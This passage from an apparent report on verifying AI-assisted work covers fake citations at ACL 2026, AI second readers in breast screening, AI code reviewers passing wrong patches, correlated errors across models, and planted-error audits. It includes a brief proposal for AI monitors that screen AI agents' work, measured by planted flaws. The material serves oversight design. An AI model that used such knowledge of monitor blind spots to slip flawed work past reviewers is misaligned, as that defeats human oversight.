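Software is well suited to checking whether cited sources exist, because the task is tedious and reference lists are long. The organisers of ACL 2026 used it on the final versions of papers that reviewers had already accepted. Senior members of the programme committee confirmed each case, and the conference rejected more than 100 papers for citing works that do not exist. Reviewers had caught many other such papers earlier.

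People have to confirm the results because most alarms are false. The software that Sakai and colleagues used flagged references in 2,950 papers, and a manual search found an invented reference in only 295 of them. An organiser who examined only papers with several flagged references would save work but miss most of the affected papers.

| Flagged references needed before a person looks | Papers to examine | Papers confirmed | Share of the 295 found |
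|---|---|---|---|
| One or more | 2,950 | 295 | 100% |
| Two or more | 694 | 172 | 58% |
| Three or more | 168 | 96 | 33% |
| Four or more | 77 | 59 | 20% |

False alarms can also distort research on the problem. In January 2026, a paper reported that 17% of the references in 50 surveys of AI research could not be traced. Its author later withdrew the figure. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, explains that the software garbled many references when it extracted them from PDFs, for instance by joining a web identifier to the text that followed. A second audit, using the PDFs' source files, found 13 fabrications among 9,012 references, or 0.14%.

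Even the improved software flagged only five of those 13 fabrications on its first pass, among 49 suspects. It classed the other eight as partial matches because their titles resembled those of real works. Nine of the 13 mixed real and invented details, for example by crediting a real system to the wrong people at the wrong conference. Two had the correct identifier of the paper they distorted, so anyone who followed the link would have reached a real paper on the right subject. İlter found the mixtures by reading the entries, with an AI's help, and comparing their authors, titles and venues with those of the real publications.

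This is also a reason to think that the large study by Zhao and colleagues undercounts invented references. The researchers searched only for titles, so a real title with false authors would have passed. İlter found 11 of the 13 invented references in two papers, whereas Zhao and colleagues found such references scattered widely. İlter's sample of 50 papers is too small to resolve the disagreement.

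Checking that a source exists does not show whether it supports the claim attached to it. Zhao and colleagues describe mismatches between real sources and claims as more common and harder to detect, and note that reliable methods are still in development. Software can help with quotations, as the court assistant in Los Angeles did when it discarded any quote it could not find in the case file. But someone still has to read the passage and judge what it means. Automatic checks are most useful if they free reviewers' time for this, and harmful if reviewers treat a clean report as a reason to skip it.

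### Making someone responsible

Most new rules on AI hold a person responsible for the result. Interim guidance for the U.S. federal courts, which the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) described to the Senate, recommends that users independently verify everything an AI produces, and holds both users and those who approve the use of AI accountable. *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025), from the journalism institute Poynter, similarly keeps journalists responsible for everything they publish. Some judges go further. José Arteaga, a magistrate judge in Pennsylvania, requires anyone filing a document to identify the AI-generated parts, name the tools and certify that all citations have been checked for accuracy, according to Law360's *Judges AI orders keep trickling in as fake citations persist*.

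Rules of this kind existed in most of the cases above but did not prevent the errors. American lawyers already certify with each brief they file that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its legal basis. Copeland had read his state bar's guidance on AI and knew that he had to check the AI's output. Neals had forbidden his staff to use AI for research, and the intern's law school had forbidden it too. Neals's main response was to put his ban in writing, which makes the rule clear but does not help anyone detect violations.

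Assigning the check itself to a named person helps more. In his sworn statement, Copeland accepted responsibility "whether cite-checking was my responsibility or not". Each of the three lawyers on the brief could have been held responsible for it, but none had the job of opening the 27 sources. At five minutes each, that would have taken one person a little over two hours.

Wingate's remedy comes closer to this. A second law clerk must now review every draft independently before it reaches him, and staff must print each cited case and attach it to the final draft. Nobody can print a case that does not exist, and a missing printout is easy to notice. The next reader can also check quotations more easily with the source attached. Printouts do not prove that anyone has read them, so the clerk could also mark and initial the passage that supports each claim. A newsroom could do the same with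 links and recordings.

Disclosing the use of AI would probably have helped in the Lacey case. Vahedy had checked the other cases and might have checked Copeland's too if Copeland had said he used AI. But Copeland knew that he had used AI and still did not check, so disclosure does not replace opening the sources. It also does not help with false references copied from a contaminated index.

Conferences disagree about how severely to treat authors who cite works that don't exist. ACL's organisers regard any such reference as a breach of ethics, whether a person or an AI produced it, and the papers they rejected had to go through the normal resubmission process. Sakai and colleagues oppose automatic penalties, because an honest author may have copied a bad entry from a database, and would rather give authors a checking tool before they submit. The two approaches can work together. Authors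 can check their own references with far less effort than reviewers can, and they have more reason to do so if false references are penalised. An author who ignores the tool's warning also has a weaker excuse.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has introduced a rule to address a different problem. Its 2027 programme committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission therefore needs a video in which an author explains the work, much as a programmer might be asked to explain a change that an agent wrote. However, an author could rehearse the explanation with an AI's help, and a fluent talk may impress reviewers as a fluent paper does. The video also doesn't show whether the references are real, since an author who understands a proof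 perfectly may still cite a paper that does not exist.

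## When the second reader is an AI

The software that looked up references for ACL did one narrow job, and people confirmed what it flagged. An organisation can also give an AI the whole second reading. An AI reader is cheap and does not become less careful because a colleague has already checked the work. But it may share the weaknesses of the AI that the first reader used, and someone has to decide how to resolve its disagreements with people. Most of the evidence on such disagreements comes from breast screening.

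### An AI reader with human arbitrators

In the London study from the start of the report, Warren and colleagues kept the first reader's original verdict on each of 45,602 women and replaced the second reader's with a Google AI's. The 22 arbitrators worked in pairs under each centre's usual rules. For comparison, they also arbitrated the cases using both human readers' original verdicts. The women's records covered 39 months, so the researchers could count cancers that nobody had found at the time.

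| Women | Two people: flagged by either | Two people: recalled after arbitration | Person and AI: flagged by either | Person and AI: recalled after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at that screening (352) | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Cancer found between screenings (136) | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| Cancer found at the next screening (235) | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| No cancer (44,879) | 8.7% | 3.5% | 11.8% | 3.2% |

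After arbitration, sensitivity was 48.0% with two people and 49.2% with a person and the AI. Both figures are low because they count cancers that appeared up to three years later, some of which were probably not yet visible. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 96.5% and 96.8%, respectively. The study ruled out a loss of more than five percentage points on either measure, as it was designed to do.

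Before arbitration, the AI and the first reader together flagged 44 of the 136 interval cancers (32.4%), about twice as many as two human readers did, but only 12 (8.8%) were still recalled after arbitration. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a companion study of the same AI, simulated replacing the second reader with it and estimated that 17.7% more cancers would be detected. With real arbitrators, detection rose only from 7.6 to 7.8 per 1,000 women, which could be chance.

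Many of the 93 decisions to overrule a correct recall were still reasonable. The researchers could check 84 of them. In 36, the AI had marked the wrong place, and an arbitrator who sees normal tissue there has good grounds to dismiss the mark, though the further tests after a recall might still have found the cancer. In another 20, the AI had marked the cancer but also other areas, and in four it had marked only one of several cancers. In the remaining 24, it had marked the cancer and nothing else.

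The arbitrators also had information that the AI lacked. About three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, which the AI doesn't analyse, and a spot that hasn't changed in three years is less worrying. The arbitrators were usually right to be sceptical. The AI had recalled 3,124 healthy women whose cases went to arbitration, and the arbitrators cleared 2,307 of them, about 25 for every correct recall they overruled. The software showed them boxes but no score or reason, so they had little to help them tell correct flags from false ones. Warren and colleagues suggest showing a confidence value and the type of abnormality for each box.

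The extra arbitrations offset part of the time saved on screen readings. Arbitrations rose by 53% overall, by 142% at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements and by 22% at the one that arbitrates every recall. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time fell by 40% if an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. Their published counts give about 34% on that assumption, close to the 32% in the companion study. An arbitration would have to take about 25 times as long as a reading to cancel out the saving. However, some services let specially trained radiographers read scans but not arbitrate, so the AI may save time for the more plentiful staff while adding work for the scarcer staff who can arbitrate.

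### Two readers only where the risk is high

In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI score determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compares the results for about 106,000 women randomly assigned to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading without AI. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) describes the rules. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination scoring 1 to 9, with the AI's marks shown only for scores of 8 or 9. Two radiologists read each examination scoring 10, and both saw the marks. About 90% of examinations had a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

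| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The detection rates come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review that also reports a 44% reduction in screen reading. The difference in sensitivity is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in interval cancers could easily be. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, yet only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared before the next screening. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have been found at the next screening or later, or perhaps never. The gain in sensitivity was in invasive cancers, not those confined to the ducts, so the extra findings are less likely to have been mostly harmless.

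MASAI is strong evidence that a programme doesn't need two people on every scan to be accurate. It is much weaker evidence about what the second person contributes, because the trial changed several things at once. Dropping the second reader for most women may have caused some cancers to be missed, while the AI's marks helped radiologists find a larger number. No group had two readers and AI marks for everyone, and none had a single reader without AI. The trial also kept the second reader for the tenth of scans where cancer was most likely. A second look should be most productive on those scans, and the low-prevalence effect should be weakest. Radiologists may have become less watchful on the low-risk scans, as Al-Bazzaz and colleagues feared. The interval cancer data show no sign of this, but they are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

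Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to isolating the effect of the second person. Two radiologists and an AI each read the same 55,581 examinations, and disagreements went to a human consensus meeting. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists could not see the AI's result. The researchers could therefore work out what each combination of readers would have found. The figures are from the review by Sossavi, Roy and Molière.

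| Readers | Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4.50 | 2.93% |
| One radiologist and AI | 4.70 | 2.80% |
| Two radiologists and AI | 4.84 | 3.1% |
| AI alone | 4.43 | 1.55% |

Adding the AI to two radiologists found about 19 more cancers and led to roughly 95 more recalls. Adding a second radiologist to one radiologist and the AI found about 8 more and led to roughly 170 more recalls. The numbers of cancers are small, but they suggest that a radiologist and the AI were less likely to miss the same cancers than two radiologists were. This advantage depends on the design, in which the first radiologist had not used the AI, so its verdict was new information.

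The wider literature is less favourable to simply replacing the second reader with an AI. Sossavi, Roy and Molière looked at 13 studies, most of them simulations on old records, and found that using AI to sort examinations cut recalls by 11% without reducing cancer detection. Replacing the second reader also kept detection about level, but its effect on recalls varied widely, and they warn that it may just shift work to arbitration.

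### AI reviewers and plausible patches

AI reviewers are already routine in software, but the revert rate at the company He and colleagues studied could not show what these reviewers miss. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested AI reviewers on errors that get past a first check. It used 90 patches (small code changes) that coding agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 passed the tests of a well-known benchmark. Stricter tests, followed by a recheck of every label, classified 55 as wrong and 35 as correct.

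Three models from the Claude 5.5 family reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The reviewers could read the whole program and run their own tests but had no access to the official fix.

| Reviewer and effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 67% | 2 | 4.4 cents |
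| Opus, medium | 47% | 2 | 9.5 cents |
| Opus, high | 45% | 2 | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet, low | 65% | 2 | 2.3 cents |
| Sonnet, medium | 60% | 3 | 2.7 cents |
| Sonnet, high | 49% | 3 | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku, low | 78% | 2 | 0.2 cents |
| Haiku, medium | 64% | 7 | 0.4 cents |
| Haiku, high | 51% | 4 | 0.8 cents |

A higher effort setting helped every model, but Opus, the largest, gained almost nothing beyond medium, while the two smaller models kept improving. Haiku at high effort stopped nearly as many wrong patches as Opus at medium, for about a twelfth of the price. Even the best setting let through 45% of the wrong patches.

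That figure probably overstates the failure. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer described the defect that made the patch wrong but judged that it did not matter. That judgement may sometimes have been right, because the stricter tests can require more than the original problem report did. Another copy of Opus compared the tests with the reports and judged that the report clearly required the tested behaviour for only 6 of the 55 wrong patches. Opus at medium or high effort accepted just one of those six. This comparison is weak evidence, because a model was assessing its own family's mistakes and no person checked its judgements. Shen and colleagues also maintain a tool that relies on such reviewers, although their results do little to promote it.

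Two of these reviewers together catch fewer wrong patches than their separate scores suggest. Opus at medium effort rejected 29 of the 55 wrong patches and Haiku at high effort rejected 27, but 22 of these were the same patches. Together they rejected 34 (62%), whereas two reviewers with the same scores but independent errors would have rejected 76%. Of the 26 that Opus accepted, Haiku also accepted 21 (81%). The disputed labels inflate this overlap, since two good reviewers should both accept a patch that is actually fine. Two models from different developers might overlap less.

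Opus had another weakness that a human colleague would be less likely to share. Given only the problem reports, it could reproduce about two-thirds of the lines in the official fixes that did not appear in the reports, so it had probably seen many of the fixes in training. At medium effort, it accepted 64% of wrong patches when it could recall the whole fix and 27% when it could recall only part. Perhaps it approved patches that resembled the fix it remembered instead of checking them against the code. Harder problems could also explain the pattern, and the issue would not arise with a company's private code.

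The AI's objections were at least easy to check. Of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch, 216 gave either a concrete input and its result or a command the reviewer had run, which a programmer can repeat in a minute. The London arbitrators were given only a box, which may be one reason so much of the AI's contribution was lost at arbitration.

An AI reviewer can do harm if it can change the work. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both since superseded. The models wrote programs for 116 contest problems and reviewed their own and each other's. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return a final program. The table gives the share of programs that passed hidden tests.

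| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 repaired 3 of Claude's 10 failed programs and broke 13 that had worked. It tended to discard the writer's approach and start again, while Claude more often repaired one fault and kept the rest. The reviewer's skill mattered more than whether the reviewer and writer came from different developers. GPT-5.5's reviews improved its own drafts but damaged those of a stronger writer.

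### How often two models make the same mistake

Organisations often choose a second model from another company, hoping it will fail on different items. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this using answers from more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often, but more accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on those questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

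If the second model gives the same wrong answer as the first, the error passes and looks confirmed. A different wrong answer would create a disagreement, and somebody would look at the item.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), a panel of nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another. The study converts their overlap into a number of independent votes:

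effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r the average correlation between two judges' errors. On the main set of questions r was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.2 votes. By the same formula, two judges are worth 1.4. When all nine agreed they were right 91% of the time, although independent judges of that quality would almost never all be wrong together. Human annotators did better, at between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes across the study's three sets of questions. However, the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and some of the sentences were ambiguous, so not every departure from it was a plain mistake.

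The gap between people and models looks wider still in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three leading models, against 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters. Together these results give some support to the view that people differ in ways that models don't, but they don't show whether this holds for people who have all just read the same AI's answer.

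Picking a model from another developer helps only a little. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 openly available models judge true and false claims, and used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Errors were less correlated between models from different developers (0.26) than between models from the same one (0.36). But pairs from different developers still both accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same developer, and with another type of classifier the share was no lower.

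Suppose two readers each accept 20% of false claims. Both will accept 9.8% of them if the correlation between their errors is 0.36, and 8.2% if it is 0.26, according to the covariance formula. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but the second reader accepts only 10%, both will accept 6.3%. An organisation choosing between a more accurate second model and one whose errors are less correlated with the first reader's should usually choose the more accurate one, unless the difference in accuracy is small.

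Using different models may help more in searching a long document for faults than in judging a single claim. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts that a Claude model had written. Two reviews by the same model, each in a fresh session, found 43% of the errors. One such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 57%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do clearly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from a stronger reviewer rather than from mixing models. Song also could not confirm that all the records of the same-model reviews were unedited.

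### Whether a model favours its own work

A model could also be a poor reviewer of its own output because it favors its own work. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) concludes from earlier research that this bias is clearest when a model scores free-form text. *Style, Not Self* (2026) reports an experiment in which models compared programs. Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75% of the time. Two other models judging the same pairs chose Claude's about 64% of the time, so other judges shared most of the preference. When the researchers gave all the programs the same style, Claude's remaining bias disappeared. DeepSeek preferred the other model's code in every comparison.

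When an AI does the second reading, mistakes it shares with the model that did the work are probably a bigger problem than favouritism. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, and this gave weaker models too much credit, especially those from the same company as the marking model. The method counted a wrong answer as right whenever it matched the marking model's own. The result can look like favouritism, but hiding the author's name would not prevent it.

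### When the second reader consults the author's AI

The first reader in London and in ScreenTrustCAD worked without the AI. In most AI-assisted work the author has already used an AI, and an organisation that makes the same AI the second reader is largely asking it the same question again. When Shen and colleagues had Opus review 20 patches again at high effort, it repeated its earlier verdict on every one. A second pass is more useful when the AI has to find faults for itself. In Song's experiment, two sessions of one model shared only about half of their combined findings, and GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its own 33 failed programs on a second pass.

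A human second reader who consults that AI keeps some independence, but nobody has measured how much in this situation. In the example with easy and hard errors, a second reader working alone caught 35% of the errors that had got past a careful user. In the DeepMind experiments by Jain and colleagues, seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict reduced people's accuracy on its mistakes by about a third. If the second reader's catch rate fell by the same proportion, it would be about 23%, and the conditional miss rate would rise from 65% to 77%. This is a rough guess, and the loss could be smaller for an expert who reads the work before consulting the AI, or larger for someone who asks the AI whether the work is correct and checks nothing else.

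The reader's judgment remains independent where it draws on something the AI did not have. The London arbitrators had the earlier mammograms, a programmer may know about a limit that no document mentions, and a cite-checker has the source. How the reader uses the AI also matters. If the reader asks it for a test that would make the program fail, the test's result does not depend on the AI's opinion, but a verdict would repeat that opinion.

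Two readers who use the same AI can let fewer errors through than two unaided readers, even though they are less independent. Suppose a good AI halves the share of errors each reader misses, from 20% to 10%, but the second reader now also misses nine-tenths of what the first misses. Then 9% of errors get past both, compared with 13% when neither used the AI. In MASAI, both radiologists saw the same AI marks on the highest-risk scans, and the programme as a whole still found more cancers than two unaided readers did. The danger is treating the second reading as fully independent. A manager who sees two signatures may not know that both reviewers used the same AI, particularly since some reviewers use AI even where a policy bans it, as happened at ICML.

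### Accuracy, cost and accountability

The case for an AI second reader's accuracy is strongest in breast screening, where trials with real patients have compared it with a second person. In ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and the AI together detected cancer best, but one radiologist and the AI did better than two radiologists. There is no such comparison in code review. Nobody gave the 90 patches to human reviewers, and the developers in the study by Tufano and colleagues, who found half of the planted problems, were looking for different problems from those in the patches.

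The AI is much cheaper if only the price of the reading counts. Shen and colleagues calculate that about one in six Django patches that pass the ordinary tests fails the stricter ones. Of 1,000 such patches, Opus at medium effort would stop about 88 of the 167 wrong ones and reject about 48 sound ones, for $95. A person would then have to check 136 rejections instead of 1,000 patches, which at ten minutes each would take 23 hours instead of 167. But 79 wrong patches would go through without a second person having seen them, and the saving is only worthwhile if most of those are minor.

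Accountability is harder to transfer to an AI. The NHS requires human readers for both readings, and at the time of the companion study its screening software required a reason for every recall, which the AI does not supply. Colleagues also cannot question the AI about its findings at a consensus meeting. A staff member therefore has to be accountable for its decisions, including those that never go to arbitration because the AI and the first reader agreed.

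That person also has to answer for how the AI is set up, since one bad setting affects every case. In the companion study, the AI ran silently at two London screening services in 2023, with a threshold based on scans from 2016. It flagged 11% and 12% of women, while the first human readers recalled 4% and 5%. The researchers noticed within about two weeks and raised the threshold, but the AI still flagged 7% and 10%. Too many recalls show up quickly in the statistics, but a threshold that is too high would be much harder to notice because the missed cancers might not appear for years.

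## Designing and testing a review workflow

Whoever is accountable for a review has to decide which work gets a second reading, what the reader sees and when, and who makes the final decision. The evidence in the earlier sections suggests the order of steps below, though no study has tested the whole sequence and every step takes time or other resources.

| Step | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
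|---|---|---|
| Select the work | Reviewers with too much to read approve it unread | Errors in unselected work go through |
| Give the reader the question and the sources, without the verdict | The reader anchors on the first answer or checks the argument instead of the case | Someone has to prepare the file, and the reader loses correct hints |
| Have the reader record a judgment | The second verdict only repeats the first | The reader redoes part of the work |
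| Reveal the AI's answer and reasons | The reader overlooks something the AI noticed | The reader may abandon a correct answer |
| Settle disagreements | The author talks the reader out of a valid objection | A skilled third person spends time on false alarms |
| Feed results back to each reader | Readers make less effort or stop expecting errors | The organisation has to keep records and plant errors |

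The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, describes two forms of double checking in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In the sequential form, the second person confirms or challenges the first person's decision. In the parallel form, both judge the case without knowing the other's view. The workflow above combines the two forms, because the second reader works after the first but commits to a judgment before seeing the first answer.

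The reader's initial record can be as short as a verdict, the passage or line of code it rests on, and how sure the reader is. The software should lock this record before showing the AI's answer. If the reader then changes the verdict, the organisation can later check whether the AI corrected a mistake or introduced one. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to build and test software, suggests tracking how many decisions have such a record and how often the reader's judgment differed from the AI's.

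Whoever settles a disagreement should see both judgments and the sources, but not who made which judgment. The reader also needs to be free in practice to disagree. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but according to the EDPS they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Under those conditions, hiding the algorithm's answer from advisers would have achieved little.

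### What a second reading costs

Suppose an organisation produces 1,000 documents a month, 20 of which still contain a serious error after the first reading. A second reading takes 15 minutes per document. The table compares conditional miss rates of 65%, as in the earlier example with easy and hard errors, and 30%. It also shows what happens if the organisation can pick out the riskiest 30% of documents and these contain 70% of the errors.

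| Documents read | Conditional miss rate | Hours | Errors caught | Hours per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 65% | 250 | 7 | 36 |
| All 1,000 | 30% | 250 | 14 | 18 |
| Riskiest 300 | 65% | 75 | 5 | 15 |
| Riskiest 300 | 30% | 75 | 10 | 8 |

Reading 300 documents well catches more errors than reading all 1,000 badly. Each document would probably take longer, since the reader has to work from the sources and write down a judgment. But even at 25 minutes per document, the 300 would take 125 hours, half as long as reading all 1,000 badly.

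The remaining 700 documents contain six errors. Reading them at the better rate would take another 175 hours and catch about four, or 42 hours for each error caught. If a reader's time costs €60 an hour, each error caught would cost about €2,500, compared with about €460 among the riskiest documents. An organisation whose errors typically cost €1,000 to fix should leave the 700 unread, while one whose errors could injure somebody should probably read them all.

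False alarms add to the time a review takes. If readers wrongly flag 5% of sound documents, a full reading produces 49 false alarms and a selective one about 14. If each flag, right or wrong, takes half an hour to settle, flags add roughly 32 hours to the full reading and 12 to the selective one.

The 30% miss rate is a target, and the organisation would have to test whether its reviewers meet it. The second readers of abstracts described earlier did better than that, but those in some of the mammography studies did much worse. Reviewing may also take more time than the AI saves. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall of George Washington University imagines an AI that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them. A bank that counted only the three minutes would overestimate the time saved.

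### When the AI chooses what people read

The amount of review saved depends on knowing which documents are risky. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. Two systems with nearly equal accuracy can therefore need different amounts of review, presumably because one gives better signals of when it is wrong.

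Many AI systems can report how confident they are, but a risk score based on the confidence of the AI that helped write a document may miss the errors that matter most here. If the first reader can see where the AI is unsure, they will probably check those passages and correct many of the errors in them. The remaining errors will tend to be ones the AI was confident about, so those documents will get a low risk score.

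If the score in the example is no better than chance at finding the remaining errors, the 300 documents it selects contain six errors instead of 14, and 75 hours of good reading catch about four. If the AI assigns such high confidence to its mistakes that the selected documents contain only three errors, the same reading catches two, which is fewer than it would catch in 300 documents picked at random.

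An AI score worked well in the Swedish MASAI trial, which used it to choose which mammograms two radiologists would read. But the AI scored the scans before anyone had read them, so no first reader had already removed the cancers that the AI would score as uncertain.

Low scores can also discourage people from looking at work they are supposed to review. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), asked employers how they used AI to score job applicants. Employers generally said that hiring managers reviewed the scores and chose the candidates. But in *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO reports that it often found evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates, so the AI was in effect rejecting those people by itself.

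It is safer to select documents for review based mostly on facts that don't come from the AI, such as how much harm an error would do, whether the case is unusual, whether the tool has recently changed, and whether the first reader can explain the result without the AI's help. The AI's score can be considered too, but it should not be enough on its own to exempt a document from review.

The organisation should also read a random sample of the documents it would otherwise skip. Reading 70 of the 700 each month takes 17.5 hours. Over a year, the sample will turn up about five errors if the risk score works as hoped and about 12 if the score is useless. In either case, one month's sample will usually contain no more than one error, so finding none in a month is not a reason to stop sampling.

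### Planting known errors

The most direct way to measure a reviewer's miss rate is to plant errors. Airports do this by adding fake threats to X-ray images of luggage. When screeners see a threat, they press a button and learn at once whether it was fake. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The system added a fake threat to 2.9% of bags.

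Screeners' scores on the fake threats predicted how well they did when people hired by the airport tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. The odds of catching a real item were nearly 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in a screener's score. However, screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they caught of the fake ones. A high score on planted errors is therefore evidence of a good reviewer, but it probably overstates the share of real errors that reviewer catches.

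Rating an individual takes a lot of planted errors. Buser and colleagues measure reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them and not luck. About 100 fake threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first impression. Decisions with consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining, call for at least 0.8, which took between 159 and 324 depending on the half-year. A standard formula gives the reliability for other numbers of tests:

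new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the known reliability and k is the new number of tests divided by the old one. With 25 planted errors instead of 100, k is 0.25 and the reliability falls from 0.7 to 0.37, so nearly two-thirds of the differences between readers would be luck. This assumes that document readers differ in skill about as much as the screeners did.

An organisation that plants errors in 3% of its 1,000 monthly documents has 30 tests a month. If four readers share them equally, each needs more than a year to complete 100 tests. The team's combined catch rate is useful much sooner, though one month's results give only a rough estimate. If the team catches 21 of the 30 errors, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 85%.

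Planted errors may also improve performance. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 32 students searched for rare letters among similar shapes. The students found 68.0% of the letters in ordinary rounds and 75.6% when the researchers added targets and pointed these out afterwards. False alarms did not clearly rise.

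But the benefit was narrow. In another of the experiments, all the planted targets were of one kind, and students became no better at finding the other kind. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the targets planted most often and did not examine more items, which may explain the result. An organisation that plants misspelled names should therefore not expect its readers to get better at noticing misread sources. The best errors to plant are copies of mistakes that an AI made and a colleague accepted.

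A fairer test plants errors in the AI's output before the first reader sees it. If the organisation puts them straight into the second reader's pile, they will include easy errors that a first reader would have removed. In the earlier example, this would give a miss rate of 20% when the conditional miss rate is 65%. Suppose the organisation plants 50 errors in the AI's output, the first readers pass 10, and the second readers catch four of those. The conditional miss rate is then 60%, and 12% of the planted errors got past everyone. Ten errors are far too few to estimate the conditional miss rate precisely.

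*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar overall measure for companies in which AI monitors screen the work of AI agents before people do. The measure would be the number of planted flaws that both the monitors and the human reviewers miss. The paper cites as a precedent American laboratories, which must test samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples or face sanctions.

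Someone has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove each one before anyone uses the document. Otherwise a law firm could file a false citation it planted to test its staff. Readers may also start to treat every error they find as a test. Buser and colleagues warn of something similar at airports, where screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no fake threat.

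In American Banker's article, the consultant Leigh Coney recommends sharing the results anonymously with the whole team. That spares people embarrassment, but the monitoring experiments described earlier suggest that people keep up their effort when they expect feedback on their own work. Readers could receive their own results privately, and managers could wait to compare individuals until they have enough results to do so fairly.

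### Audits and override rates

Planted errors test readers only on mistakes that somebody thought to plant. An audit, in which a person with more time rechecks a sample of approved work against its sources, can find others. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends recording how serious each defect in AI-generated work was and whether it was found during review, after review, or once the work was in use. It also recommends recording whether an AI helped with the review. An organisation could then see whether readers miss errors more often when they use an AI.

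Small audits are easy to over-interpret. Suppose an auditor rechecks 100 approved documents and finds nothing wrong. Up to about 3% of approved documents could still be faulty, because at that rate a sample of 100 would contain no faulty documents about one time in 20. That would be 30 in every 1,000, more than the 20 faulty documents the organisation had before the second reading. The EDPS adds that sampling usually finds errors after they have done harm, and doesn't help people whose cases are not in the sample. It suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

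Many organisations watch the override rate, the share of cases in which a reader rejects the AI's answer. It is easy to collect. An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. This figure doesn't show whether the officers were rubber-stamping. If the system were correct 95% of the time, officers who overrode only its mistakes would produce the same figure as officers who overrode 5% of cases at random and made the decisions worse.

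*Builder, Defender, Breaker* therefore compares the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, and treats a reader who never overrides a fallible machine as not reviewing. That conclusion is fair only after the reader has reviewed enough documents. If 2% of documents are faulty, even a perfect reader has a 36% chance of finding nothing to override in the first 50. After 200 the chance is below 2%, and a manager should question a reader who still hasn't overridden anything. A target for overrides would be a mistake, because readers could meet it by rejecting sound work.

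### Estimating the errors nobody found

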